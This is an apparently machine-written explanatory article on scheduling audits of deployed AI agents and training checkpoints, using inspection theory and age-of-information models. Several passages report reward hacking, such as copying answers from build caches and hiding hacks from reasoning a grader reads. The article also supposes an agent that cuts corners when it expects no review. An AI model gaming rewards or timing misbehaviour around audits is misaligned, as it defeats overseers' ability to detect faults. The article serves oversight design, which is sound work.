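# How Often to Audit Deployed AI Agents and Test Training Checkpoints

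## What an audit schedule is for

An audit of an AI system is any check that can reveal a fault in it. For example, engineers may run test questions on a half-trained model, or a reviewer may read the work that an AI agent did last week. (An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with little human help, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.) An audit schedule is the rule for when to run these checks, such as every Monday, at random, after each software update, or whenever someone has time.

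The schedule matters because an audit result describes the model only at the time of testing. A model that passed on Monday may fail on Thursday, and nobody will know until the next audit. More frequent audits reveal failures sooner but take more money, computing time and staff attention. Other fields have worked on this problem for longer. Engineers decide when to inspect machines that wear out, and economists study how regulators should time their visits to firms that may be hiding violations. Much of their mathematics also applies to AI, though a language model can change in ways that a railway track does not.

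### What changes between two audits

Training adjusts a model's weights, its internal numbers, in many small steps. Developers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, which evaluators can test while training continues. New abilities and unwanted behaviors can appear between one checkpoint and the next. A common unwanted behavior is reward hacking, which can arise during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. The model may learn to get the score without doing the task.

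*Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that models in a coding environment called CodeWorld recovered the code they were supposed to write from leftover build folders and caches. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. The second figure is more worrying because anyone watching only the reward would have counted those attempts as successes.

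*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the training of two models. The developers screened for leaks before training and removed those they found. They also audited samples of the agents' work throughout the run, because the changing model might discover shortcuts that the screening had missed. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts in both models, and a grader cancelled the reward for each one it caught. The true share may be higher, since this figure includes only the hacks that the checks caught.

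Evaluators can examine a past training run only at its saved checkpoints. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) studies how often models hack, and how often they say so, as training goes on. For one environment, it covers 67 checkpoints from 18 runs. The selection method steps forward through the saved checkpoints and picks the next one whenever the reward has risen by a set amount. Where saved checkpoints were sparse, the study could miss whole levels of reward between them.

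A deployed agent can change after its training is over. The company that hosts the model can switch to a new version, and the operator can add tools or rewrite the standing instructions (the "system prompt"). New users also bring new kinds of request.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that led to problems with its coding agent in the spring of 2026. On March 4 the company lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning, and users complained that it seemed less intelligent. On March 26 a change meant to save computation introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 the company added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, which made the agent's code worse. The three changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. The API for the same models was unaffected, so a test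 of the model alone would have found nothing wrong.

Changes on the host's side are harder to see because the customer may not be notified. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave Claude models 25 programming prompts through the ordinary web interface. One database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test, but the next day the same prompt produced a function that failed a test for safe encoding. They suspect an unannounced change in the infrastructure. That is possible, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change.

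*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a larger change, in a study of agents that adapt to the preferences of a model grading them. With one dated version of GPT-4o as the grader, the measured coupling averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, under the same protocol and the same version name, it was zero in all eight. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update to the model. A fault in the experiment's own software could also produce exactly zero every time, although the researchers checked the protocol and the address they were calling. In either case, the May result did not predict the June result.

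*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, draws the natural conclusion that a one-off evaluation is inadequate for a system whose parts keep changing. It recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set drawn from changed conditions. It also offers a simple measure of drift between version *t* and the next:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

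Here $g_t(x)$ is the kind of outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*, such as answering, refusing or passing the matter to a human. If the kind of outcome changes for 30 of 1,000 test requests, *D* is 3%. Those 30 changes need review, and some may be improvements. *D* doesn't detect when a correct answer becomes a wrong one, because both count as answering, so correctness needs a separate check. Testing at every update works only when updates are announced, so the auditor also needs a time-based schedule to cover unannounced ones.

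### Three purposes, and why they pull apart

An auditor may want to know what state a system is in now, to catch a fault soon after it starts, or to deter an agent that could choose to misbehave. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that countries do not divert material into weapons. Its booklet, IAEA (1983), separates these purposes by what the inspected country is doing. If the country has diverted nothing, inspection gives other countries assurance. If it is considering diversion, inspection should deter it, and if it has already diverted material, inspection should detect that. Inspections had usually provided assurance, since the agency had not found a single case of diversion in some twenty years.

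Knowing an AI system's current state matters most when a decision depends on it. Someone about to release a model, or to give an agent access to a payment system, needs an audit result that is still true that day. One audit just before the decision is enough, and it is more useful than ten spread over the past year if the last of those is two months old and the system has changed since.

Audits meant to catch faults early have no special day to aim for, because a fault can start at any time and does harm until someone notices. They have to be spread out, and closer together where harm mounts quickly. The same trade-off appears within a single task. If people check only at the end, an early error can spoil everything after it, but checking every step is tedious. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished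 13.54% faster with confirmation points at intervals chosen by a model of this trade-off than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment did not include a group that checked every step, so it shows the drawback of checking too late but relies on the model for the drawback of checking too often.

Deterrence has to work before there is any fault to find, so it depends on what the agent expects. According to the IAEA booklet, safeguards must be effective and must also *look* effective to the country under inspection. A fixed calendar can weaken deterrence. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) describes the "window dressing" that announced dates invite. A firm works hard as the inspection approaches and slackens once it is over, because it knows the next one is far off.

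Varas and colleagues model the conflict between these purposes mathematically. In their model, a firm's quality moves between high and low, partly by luck and partly through effort that the regulator cannot see, and each inspection makes the current quality public. If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at regular intervals, because an inspection straight after the last one would reveal little new. Random inspections, with the same chance of a visit at every moment, are better when the main aim is to make the firm put in effort. A regulator who wants both should mix the two. Varas and colleagues point to aircraft, which get routine checks after every 400 to 600 hours of flight, and to restaurants, where hygiene inspectors tend to come unannounced. The firm in their model makes an effort because it has a reputation to protect, so an audit could deter an AI agent only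 if the agent also had something to lose.

How often to audit depends on what the audit is for. A company could reasonably test a model before each release, review its agents' work every week and add a few surprise checks.

### Faults that happen and faults that are chosen

A fault is a hidden change for the worse in a system's behaviour, or a dangerous capability that has appeared unnoticed. Some faults arise by chance. According to an Anthropic status notice reproduced in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), a bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's replies between August 5 and September 4, 2025, and got worse in the last week. Its timing did not depend on when anyone was testing.

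Other faults grow gradually. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. The company noticed that November but was not alarmed. The habit grew over later versions, and the company did not find the cause until after GPT-5.4. A training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the habit too. No test score had dropped during this time. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins, which makes goblins nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. An auditor who sampled only the default personality could easily have missed them.

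A chosen fault is one whose timing or visibility depends on the audits. For example, an agent might cut corners only in weeks when it expects no review. The auditor can treat faults from chance or drift as starting independently of the audit schedule, and ask only how long they will stay hidden. With chosen faults, changing the schedule may also change when they occur or how visible they are.

Drawing the line this way doesn't require judging intentions, which helps with borderline cases. Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the grader could see the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in that reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning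 its hacks about as often as before. Training with a grader that could see the reasoning therefore made the reasoning less useful for detecting hacks, whether or not the model decided to hide anything.

### The quantities, and an example to carry through

A few quantities describe most scheduling problems. The values on the right are for a made-up example, a single agent that a company uses every day, and are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

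| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate, λ | Expected number of new faults per day | 0.005 (one per 200 days) |
| Damage rate, *d* | Cost of each day that a fault goes undetected | $2,000 |
| Audit cost, *c* | Cost of one audit, including staff, computing and interruption | $500 |
| Interval, *T* | Time between two audits, or its average if the times vary | To be chosen |
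| Detection probability, *q* | Chance that one audit reveals a fault that is present | 1, unless stated |

The detection delay is the time from when a fault starts to when someone knows about it, which can be shorter than the time until the fault is fixed. In the Claude Code case, users complained soon after the March 4 change, but Anthropic spent much of the 34 days trying to make the new setting clearer before dropping it.

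Perfect detection, *q* = 1, is the most optimistic of these assumptions. Anthropic's evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems users were reporting, and several weeks of internal testing had missed the harmful line in the system prompt. One test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. *q* can also change over time. In the Google run, reading only the model's reasoning could have revealed at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

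The example also assumes that faults arise by chance, independently of one another and of the audits, and that each does its own damage even if two overlap. Only an audit reveals them, which is a pessimistic assumption, since users reported the problem in the Claude Code case. Audit results arrive immediately, there are no false alarms, and the company repairs a fault as soon as it knows of it. The calculation leaves out the cost of the repair.

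If the company audits every day, no fault runs for more than a day, but the audits cost $182,500 a year at $500 each, and about 199 of every 200 find nothing. If it audits once a year, it spends only $500 a year on audits, but a fault that is equally likely to begin on any date runs for six months on average before an audit finds it and does about $365,000 of damage. A fault that begins the day after an audit costs nearly twice that. The interval with the lowest total cost is between a day and a year.

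## Age of information: how out of date the last audit is

Age of information is the time since the newest available audit result was true of the system. If a company tests its agent on a Monday and gets the results on Thursday, they are three days old when they arrive and nine days old by the following Wednesday. Communications engineers developed the metric, at first for networks of vehicles that exchange messages. Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides (2015), in *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management*, define it for anyone who receives time-stamped updates:

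$$\Delta(t) = t - U(t)$$

Here $U(t)$ is the time when the sender took the newest measurement that has arrived by time *t*. For an audit, $U(t)$ is the date of the test, not the date on the report.

### Average age and peak age

Age plotted against time forms a sawtooth. It rises by one day per day until a new result arrives, then drops to the turnaround time *D*, because the new result is already as old as the time it took to produce. If a company tests on days 0, 10 and 20 and each result takes 3 days, the results arrive on days 3, 13 and 23. Age is 3 days on day 3, rises to 13 by day 13, and then falls back to 3.

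Costa and colleagues call the value just before each drop the peak age. For a periodic schedule it is *D* + *T*, or 13 days here. The average age is the area under the graph divided by the time it covers. Over one interval, that area is a large triangle with sides *D* + *T* minus a small one with sides *D*:

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\frac{(D+T)^2}{2}-\frac{D^2}{2}\right] = D + \frac{T}{2}$$

The example gives 3 + 5 = 8 days.

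If audits never miss a fault, the same two numbers describe the detection delay. When a fault starts at a random time, the next audit comes *T*/2 later on average, and its result arrives *D* after that. When a fault starts just after an audit, the delay is the full *D* + *T*.

Shortening the analysis by a day therefore lowers the average age by a full day, while shortening the interval between audits by a day lowers it by only half a day. The table compares two ways of reducing the average from 8 days to 6, at the $500 per audit assumed earlier.

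| Schedule | Average age | Peak age | Audits per year | Audit cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 days, results in 3 | 8 days | 13 days | 36.5 | $18,250 |
| Every 10 days, results in 1 | 6 days | 11 days | 36.5 | $18,250, plus the cost of faster analysis |
| Every 6 days, results in 3 | 6 days | 9 days | 60.8 | $30,417 |

If a fault occurs every 200 days and does $2,000 of damage a day, cutting the delay by two days saves about $7,300 a year. The extra audits cost over $12,000, so they are not worth it for this purpose. Faster analysis is worth it if it costs less than $7,300. The extra audits reduce the peak age more than faster analysis does, which matters to a company that worries most about the worst case.

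Auditing more often can even make the information older. If one team analyses the results in order, a queue forms when audits come too quickly. Kosta, Pappas and colleagues (2018), in *The Cost of Delay in Status Updates and their Value*, give the average age for a standard queue, in which both the gaps between samples and the processing times vary at random:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\mu}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\rho} + \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho}\right)$$

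Here 1/μ is the average processing time and ρ is the share of time the team is busy. If an analysis takes three days on average, auditing every 15 days gives an average age of about 18 days, and auditing every 6 days lowers it to 10.5. Auditing every three and a third days keeps the team busy 90% of the time and raises the average age to about 31 days.

One remedy is to discard some samples. Costa and colleagues study a rule that lets only one sample wait for processing and replaces it when a newer one arrives. This suits a receiver that needs only the current state. An auditor may need the older sample as well, because last week's transcripts could be the only record of a fault that has since disappeared.

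### Uneven gaps

Few real schedules have equal gaps, since staff go on holiday and audits bunch up before a release. Let *S* be the gap between one audit and the next, and suppose that results arrive at once. During each gap the age climbs from zero to *S*, so the area under the graph is a triangle of size *S*²/2. Dividing the average triangle by the average gap gives the average age:

$$\frac{E[S^2]}{2E[S]}$$

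*E* stands for the average over all gaps. Equal gaps of 10 days give an average age of 100/20 = 5 days. Alternating gaps of 5 and 15 days also average 10 days, but their squares average 125, so the average age is 125/20 = 6.25 days. The average is higher because the long gaps cover three quarters of the days, and the last audit is on average 7.5 days old during a long gap, compared with 2.5 days during a short one.

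Bunching can raise the average age much more than this. Suppose a company audits ten times in every 100 days, with nine gaps of one day and then one of 91. It can truthfully report an audit every ten days on average, but the average age of its last audit is 41 days. Anyone who sets or checks an audit requirement should ask for the longest gap as well as the number of audits. Random schedules have uneven gaps by design, and a later section compares their delays with those of fixed schedules.

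### When an old result is still true

Age measures only the time since the last audit. *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources* (Zanni, Assaad and Soleymani, 2026) points out that an old result can still be accurate if nothing has changed, and a recent one can already be wrong. The Claude Code changes of spring 2026 show both. An audit on March 3 would have become inaccurate the next day, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. Based on the changes in Anthropic's account, an audit on March 5 would have stayed accurate for three weeks, until the memory bug of March 26.

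The age of incorrect information measures how long the auditor's belief has been wrong. Write $X_t$ for the true state of the system at time *t* and $\hat{X}_t$ for what the auditor believes it to be. The metric is the time since the two last agreed:

$$t - \max\{\tau \le t : X_\tau = \hat{X}_\tau\}$$

The metric stays at zero while the belief is right and grows by one for each period in which it is wrong. A new audit can bring it back to zero, but so can a change in the system. Someone who tested Claude Code for the memory bug on March 20 and again on April 20 would have found nothing either time, but their belief would have been wrong for 15 days in between, until Anthropic fixed the bug. The metric also counts the opposite mistake, in which a company keeps a repaired agent switched off.

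The two metrics can differ greatly. In the running example, with audits every 10 days and immediate results, the average age of information is 5 days. The average age of incorrect information is only about λ*T*²/6, or two hours, because it is zero whenever there is no undetected fault, and an undetected fault is present only about λ*T*/2 of the time, or 2.5%. If the company doubles the interval, the average age of information and the share of time with an undetected fault both double, while the average age of incorrect information quadruples.

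Which of these measures to minimise depends on how harm builds up. If every day of a fault costs $2,000, as in the example, the company should minimise the share of days with an undetected fault. The age of incorrect information gives more weight to long faults, since a ten-day fault adds 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 to the running total, while ten one-day faults add 10. It suits faults whose daily harm grows over time, such as errors that later work builds on.

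An auditor cannot work out the age of incorrect information from dates alone, because that requires knowing the true state. Version age is easier to use. *Optimal Sampling and Actuation for Real-Time Monitoring of Markov Sources* (Salimnejad, Ephremides and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the number of versions by which the monitor lags behind the source. For an AI system, it is the number of updates since the last audit. A customer who last audited Claude Code on March 1 had a version age of at least two by April 1. A reworded instruction and a new model each count as one update, and customers can count only the updates that the host announces.

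Another approach keeps ordinary age but changes the penalty for it. Kosta and colleagues consider three penalties for information of age *t*, each with a rate α that the user sets:

- linear, α*t*
- exponential, $e^{\alpha t} - 1$
- logarithmic, $\log(\alpha t + 1)$

They recommend the exponential penalty when the source's current state is a poor predictor of its later states, and the logarithmic one when the source changes slowly. By this reasoning, a model in the middle of reinforcement learning should have a steeper penalty than a finished model that its host rarely changes. The exponential penalty needs a cap, because an old result can't be worse than no information.

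Kosta and colleagues also define the value of an update as the share of the current penalty that it removes. On the schedule with a 10-day interval and 3-day turnaround, each result cuts the age from 13 days to 3. With α = 0.1 per day, this removes 77% of the linear, 87% of the exponential and 69% of the logarithmic penalty.

### Monitors that must pay to look

An auditor can decide after each result how long to wait before the next audit, instead of fixing the whole schedule in advance. Several papers from 2026 study this decision for a monitor that learns about a source only by querying it, when each query uses resources.

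In the model of Zanni and colleagues, the source moves at random among a few states, with transition probabilities that the monitor knows. In each period, the monitor either waits or sends a query, which may fail to return an answer. Each query carries a penalty, and the monitor aims to minimise the sum of these penalties and the age of incorrect information, with later periods counting for less. It sees neither the state nor how long its guess has been wrong, so it acts on a belief, meaning a probability for each combination of the two.

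A two-state example from *Minimizing Age of Incorrect Information in Pull-Based Remote Estimation* (Cosandal, Ulukus and Akar, 2026) shows how a monitor's belief about a system changes between queries. The states could stand for a healthy and a faulty system. In each period, a healthy system stays healthy with probability 0.99, and a faulty one stays faulty with probability 0.80. Three periods after seeing a fault, the monitor should still put the chance of one at 52%. After four periods the chance falls to 42%, so the monitor's best guess switches to "healthy" even though it has not checked again. In simulations with evenly spaced queries, a monitor that updated its guess this way did substantially better than one that kept assuming the last state it saw.

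Zanni and colleagues prove that the monitor's belief depends only on the last state it observed and the time since then. If queries never fail, the best policy is a table with one waiting time for each state. In the running example, every audit leaves the agent healthy, either because it had no fault or because the company repaired it. The table therefore has a single entry, and a periodic schedule is optimal. If a recently repaired agent were more likely to fail again, the table would have two entries, with a shorter wait after a repair.

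The savings depend on how fast the source changes. Zanni and colleagues simulated sources with five states, where each query cost 1.5 units and had an 80% chance of being answered. For a source that stayed in the same state 92% of the time, the best policy had a total cost of 5.29, against 13.71 for querying in every period. For a volatile source, the figures were 10.91 and 14.87. However, querying in every period is easy to beat, and these figures don't compare the best policy with a well-chosen fixed interval.

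Cosandal and colleagues compare their query policies with fixed schedules in a setting where each answer arrives one period late. The source may change in the meantime, so even a new answer leaves the monitor unsure of the current state. They trained a neural network to choose when to query, based on the monitor's belief about the source's state and a limit on the average number of queries. In an example with eight states and queries allowed in 60% of periods, the average age of incorrect information was around 10% lower than with nearly even spacing, a modest gain given that the monitor knew the source's transition probabilities exactly. A simpler policy, which chose how long to wait based on the last state seen, lost its advantage over even spacing as the states became more alike.

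Choosing what to check may matter as much as choosing when. *When and Which Sensor to Observe?* (Cosandal, Ulukus and Akar, 2026) studies a monitor with several sensors, each of which shows part of the state and carries its own penalty for use. A company with separate tests for security and honesty has a similar choice. One simulation tracked an object on a grid with one sensor for each coordinate, and another tracked temperature, fire and freezing with three sensors. In both, belief-based policies beat the simpler approaches of querying at random, taking the sensors in turn, and taking them in turn but repeating failed queries. Taking turns did better than random querying on the grid but worse in the fire example, so neither is a safe default.

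A small audit team with many agents to watch faces the same question. Zanni and colleagues simulated nine sources with only two queries per period. They queried the two sources with the highest priority scores, calculated from the last state seen and the time since. The resulting penalty was 25% lower than with two random picks in one setting, and 38% lower in another that gave future penalties more weight. They did not test a simple rotation, which would also have avoided leaving any source unchecked for long.

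Audits can also slow down the work they check. *Age and Stability Trade-offs in Remote Monitoring Systems* (Sathyavageeswaran, Sarwate and colleagues, 2026) models a factory camera whose processor slows down whenever it sends a status report. In the main example, an average of 0.4 jobs arrive per period, and the processor finishes a job in a given period with probability 0.5 normally and 0.3 while reporting. By the paper's formulas, reporting at random in 25% of periods gives an average age of 5.5 periods and an average backlog of 4.4 jobs. Reporting in 40% of periods cuts the age to 3.6 periods but raises the backlog to 11.6 jobs. The best policy allows information to get older when the backlog is long, and random reporting was the worst of the four policies compared. An auditor who copied the best policy would mostly see the agent when it was not busy, and could miss faults that appear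 only under heavy load.

### Applying the models to AI systems

The arithmetic of turnaround times and gaps carries over, since it needs only the dates of audits and results. The belief-based policies, however, all assume that the monitor knows the transition probabilities, and Cosandal and colleagues' paper on sensors leaves unknown probabilities to future work. A company whose agent develops a fault every 200 days would see fewer than two a year, far too few to estimate how the risk varies from one state to another. Each new model version could also change the probabilities. The company can still use the rough ordering, waiting less time after a repair or a major update and longer when a system has been stable.

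Audits also differ from the queries in these models because their failures can go unnoticed. The monitor knows when a query has failed because no answer comes back, but an audit that misses a fault looks exactly like a pass. If an audit detects 80% of faults, a clean result ten days after the agent was last known to be healthy still leaves about a 1% chance that the agent has a fault. An auditor can include that 1% in its later estimates, but only if it has a realistic estimate of the detection probability.

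A monitor that can see the source can send far fewer updates by choosing when to send them. Salimnejad and colleagues study a sampler that watches a source with three states and decides when to send an update. For a fast-changing source, holding the average age of incorrect information to 1.3 required updates in 67% of periods if the sampler chose the periods at random, but only 30% if it sent updates only when the receiver's information was wrong. An outside auditor can't time its audits this way, but the company that hosts a model knows when it has changed something and could tell its customers.

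Surprisingly, sending updates only when the source had just changed required slightly more updates than random sending, at 70%. This is probably because, when such an update fails to get through, the receiver's error can last until the next change. Similarly, if a company audits an agent only after updating it and the audit misses a fault, the fault could go undetected until the next update.

None of these sources reacts to being observed. When an agent chooses its faults, the transition probabilities depend on the audit schedule, so waiting times calculated from past audits may be wrong as soon as the auditor starts using them.

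## The best interval when faults do not anticipate audits

When faults start by chance, the best interval minimises the combined cost of audits and undetected faults. *Optimum Checking Procedures* (Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, 1963) sets out the standard version of this problem, and *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) restates it. A machine starts in working order and breaks down at a random time, and only an inspection can reveal the breakdown. Inspections are instant, cost a fixed amount each, never miss a breakdown and never cause one. The owner loses a fixed amount per day from the breakdown until the next inspection. The owner knows how likely a breakdown is at each age of the machine and picks the inspection dates that minimise the expected cost.

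The same description fits a company auditing an AI agent, with a hidden fault in place of the breakdown.

### The square-root rule

Suppose a company audits every *T* days. Its audits cost *c*/*T* a day. New faults start at a rate of λ a day, and each runs for *T*/2 days on average before the next audit, doing *d* dollars of damage a day. The total cost per day is

$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda d T}{2}$$

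The cost is lowest where its slope, $-c/T^2 + \lambda d/2$, is zero:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda d}}$$

In the running example, a fault starts every 200 days and does $2,000 of damage a day, and an audit costs $500. The best interval is therefore √(1,000/10) = 10 days. The company then spends $50 a day on audits and loses $50 a day to undetected faults, for a total of $100 a day. The total would be $505 a day with daily audits and over $1,800 a day with yearly audits.

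The cost of audits always equals the cost of undetected faults at the best interval, so a company can use its own records to check quickly whether it audits too often or too rarely. If it spent $40,000 on audits last year and lost $5,000 to undetected faults, it probably audits too often.

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Toshio Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, points out that a formula of the same form gives the time a shop should wait between stock orders, with the cost of placing an order replacing the audit cost. Engineers use a closely related formula to decide how often to save checkpoints during training.

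The formula is exact for the running example, where overlapping faults each cause separate damage. In the 1963 model, a machine can break down only once before the next inspection, so the formula is an approximation there. The exact condition in *Inspection Policies* is $e^{\lambda T} - (1 + \lambda T) = \lambda c/d$, which gives an interval of 9.9 days instead of 10.

The approximation works as long as the interval is much shorter than the usual time between faults. Leung (2005), in *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, considers a machine that earns $1,000 a day, breaks down every 100 days on average and costs $5,000 to replace. If an inspection costs $100, the exact best interval is 4.66 days, and the square-root rule gives 4.5. If an inspection costs $90,000, the exact best interval is 467 days, but the rule gives 134. Inspecting every 134 days would lose about $148 a day,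 while inspecting every 467 days would earn about $9 a day. The rule fails here because it ignores the fact that a stopped machine cannot stop again, and so lets the expected damage grow with the square of the interval.

### How accurate the inputs need to be

The cost changes little near the best interval, as the running example shows.

| Interval | Audits per day | Damage per day | Total per day |
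|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $500 | $5 | $505 |
| 5 days | $100 | $25 | $125 |
| 7 days | $71 | $35 | $106 |
| 10 days | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| 14 days | $36 | $70 | $106 |
| 20 days | $25 | $100 | $125 |
| 40 days | $12.50 | $200 | $212.50 |

Auditing weekly or fortnightly for convenience, instead of at the best interval, raises a company's cost by only 6%. In general, an interval *r* times the best one multiplies the cost by (*r* + 1/*r*)/2, so an interval half or twice as long as the best one adds 25%.

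This makes the rule usable even when the fault rate is uncertain. Suppose the company plans for one fault every 200 days, but faults start every 50 days. It audits every 10 days when it should audit every 5, and pays $250 a day instead of $200. If faults start every 800 days, it pays $62.50 a day instead of $50. A fourfold error in λ raises costs by 25% in either direction, because the square root turns it into a twofold error in the interval. Errors in the damage rate have the same effect, and the two can compound. If the company underestimates both fourfold, its interval is four times too long and its costs are more than double the minimum.

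A company still needs an estimate of λ for an agent with no known faults. If frequent, reliable audits have found nothing in 200 days of operation, the true rate could still be 0.015 a day, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of running for 200 days without a fault. A cautious company could plan for that rate and audit every 5.8 days.

Engineers have found that simple schedules do nearly as well as elaborate ones. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) cites studies of single components in which inspecting at regular intervals, or whenever the estimated probability of failure passed a fixed threshold, cost about as much as following a fully optimised plan. Chipoyera (2017), in *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance*, finds that spreading inspections evenly over a fixed period may sacrifice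 little profit for a common family of failure distributions.

A company that cannot put a price on a day of undetected misbehaviour could instead maximise the share of time that the agent is both running and healthy. *An Optimum Inspection Policy for a One-Unit System with Preventive Maintenance* (Adachi and Nishida, 1983) does much the same for a machine that has to stop during inspections. If an audit takes the agent offline for *a* days, the best interval is roughly √(2*a*/λ). With one fault every 200 days and an hour offline per audit, that is about four days. This approach treats a faulty agent as no worse than one that is switched off, so it is better suited to faults that make the agent useless than to faults that make it harmful.

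### When the fault rate changes

Adachi and Nishida note that equal intervals are the best possible schedule only when the fault rate is constant. For a changing rate, Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, replaced the list of audit dates with a density *n*(*t*), the number of audits per day around time *t*. The gap between audits is then about 1/*n*(*t*) and the average delay is half of that. The cost per day at time *t* is

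$$c\,n(t) + \frac{\lambda(t)\,d}{2n(t)}$$

and the density that minimises it is

$$n(t) = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda(t)\,d}{2c}}$$

This applies the square-root rule separately at each moment. Audits should become twice as frequent if either the fault rate or the damage rate quadruples. The damage rate could quadruple, for example, because the agent gains access to customers' accounts. The company sets audit dates by adding up the density day by day and auditing each time the total reaches a whole number.

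Suppose an agent has just had a major update, and its fault rate starts at 0.02 a day and falls as $0.02/(1+t/30)^2$. With the other values from the running example, the audits come on about days 5, 12, 19, 28, 39 and 52. Each gap is 18% longer than the one before.

Machines that wear out need the opposite pattern. *Scheduling Screening Inspections for Replaceable and Non-Replaceable Systems* (Aral, 2007) reports the 1963 result that the gaps between inspections should never lengthen if the failure rate is rising. In an example from Kaio and Osaki, a machine lasts 200 days on average and becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The best schedule has the first inspection after 123 days, followed by gaps of 77, 70 and 67 days. Three simpler methods, including one based on Keller's density, cost at most 0.5% more than this schedule.

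An update can also introduce a fault at once, as the three Claude Code changes did. An extra audit right after an update is worthwhile if the damage it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. In the running example, with the next scheduled audit five days away, catching a fault immediately would prevent $10,000 of damage and an audit costs $500, so the extra audit is worthwhile if the update has more than a 5% chance of introducing a fault.

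When the fault rate changes, the threshold policy from structural engineering changes the audit interval more than the square-root rule does. In the running example, the chance of a new fault reaches about 5% after 10 days. If the company always audited at 5% and the fault rate quadrupled, it would audit every 2.5 days and pay $250 a day, compared with $200 at the square-root rule's 5-day interval. The threshold should therefore rise when faults become more frequent.

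Keller also gives a minimax solution, meaning the schedule with the lowest worst-case cost, for an owner who does not know the probability of failure at all. Suppose that the company plans for *H* days and wants to limit its costs up to the discovery of the first fault. If that fault starts on day *t*, the company has already paid for *N*(*t*) audits, and the fault runs for about half a gap. The cost is

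$$c\,N(t) + \frac{d}{2n(t)}$$

The worst case is lowest when this sum is the same for every *t*. Otherwise the company could shift audits towards the dates when a fault would cost most. Solving for *N*(*t*) gives

$$N(t) = \sqrt{\frac{dH}{c}}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{t}{H}}\right)$$

Over 100 days, with the usual costs, this means 20 audits and a worst case of $10,000. The first gap is 9.75 days, and each later gap is half a day shorter than the one before. With evenly spaced audits, the lowest possible worst case by the same calculation is about $14,100.

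The gaps between audits shrink because the loss from a late fault is added to a larger bill for earlier audits. Shrinking gaps make sense for a trial with a fixed end, but a company that runs an agent indefinitely cannot recover what it spent on past audits, so that spending is no reason to audit more often. The company would do better to apply the square-root rule with a cautious estimate of the fault rate. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (2001) extends the minimax approach to inspections that take time or miss failures.

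*A note on checking schedules with finite horizon* (Viscolani, 1991) shows that even with known failure probabilities, there may be no best schedule if the calculation stops at a set date, because the cost of inspections no longer limits their frequency near the end. A low enough cap on the total number of inspections solves this.

### Audits that miss faults

So far, every audit has revealed any fault that was present. If an audit finds a fault only with probability *q*, and each audit is a fresh chance to find it, the average number of audits needed is 1/*q*. The first comes *T*/2 after the fault starts, on average, and each further one adds *T*:

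$$\text{average delay} = \frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Putting this delay into the cost formula gives a new best interval:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda d\,(1/q - 1/2)}}$$

Kaio and Osaki arrive at the same correction using an audit density. In the running example it has these effects:

| Detection probability | Best interval | Average delay | Total cost per day |
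|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 5 days | $100 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 days | 6.1 days | $122 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 days | 8.7 days | $173 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 days | 15 days | $300 |

At *q* = 0.5, a company that kept auditing every 10 days would pay $200 a day.

A company can also use the formula to choose between a cheap audit and a thorough one. The lowest achievable cost depends on the audit only through *c*(1/*q* − 1/2), so the better audit is the one with the smaller value. For a $500 audit that finds half of all faults, the value is 750. An audit that finds 80% of faults is therefore a better choice if it costs less than $1,000, and a perfect audit is better if it costs less than $1,500. The number of transcripts or test questions examined affects both *c* and *q*, and a later section covers how to choose that number.

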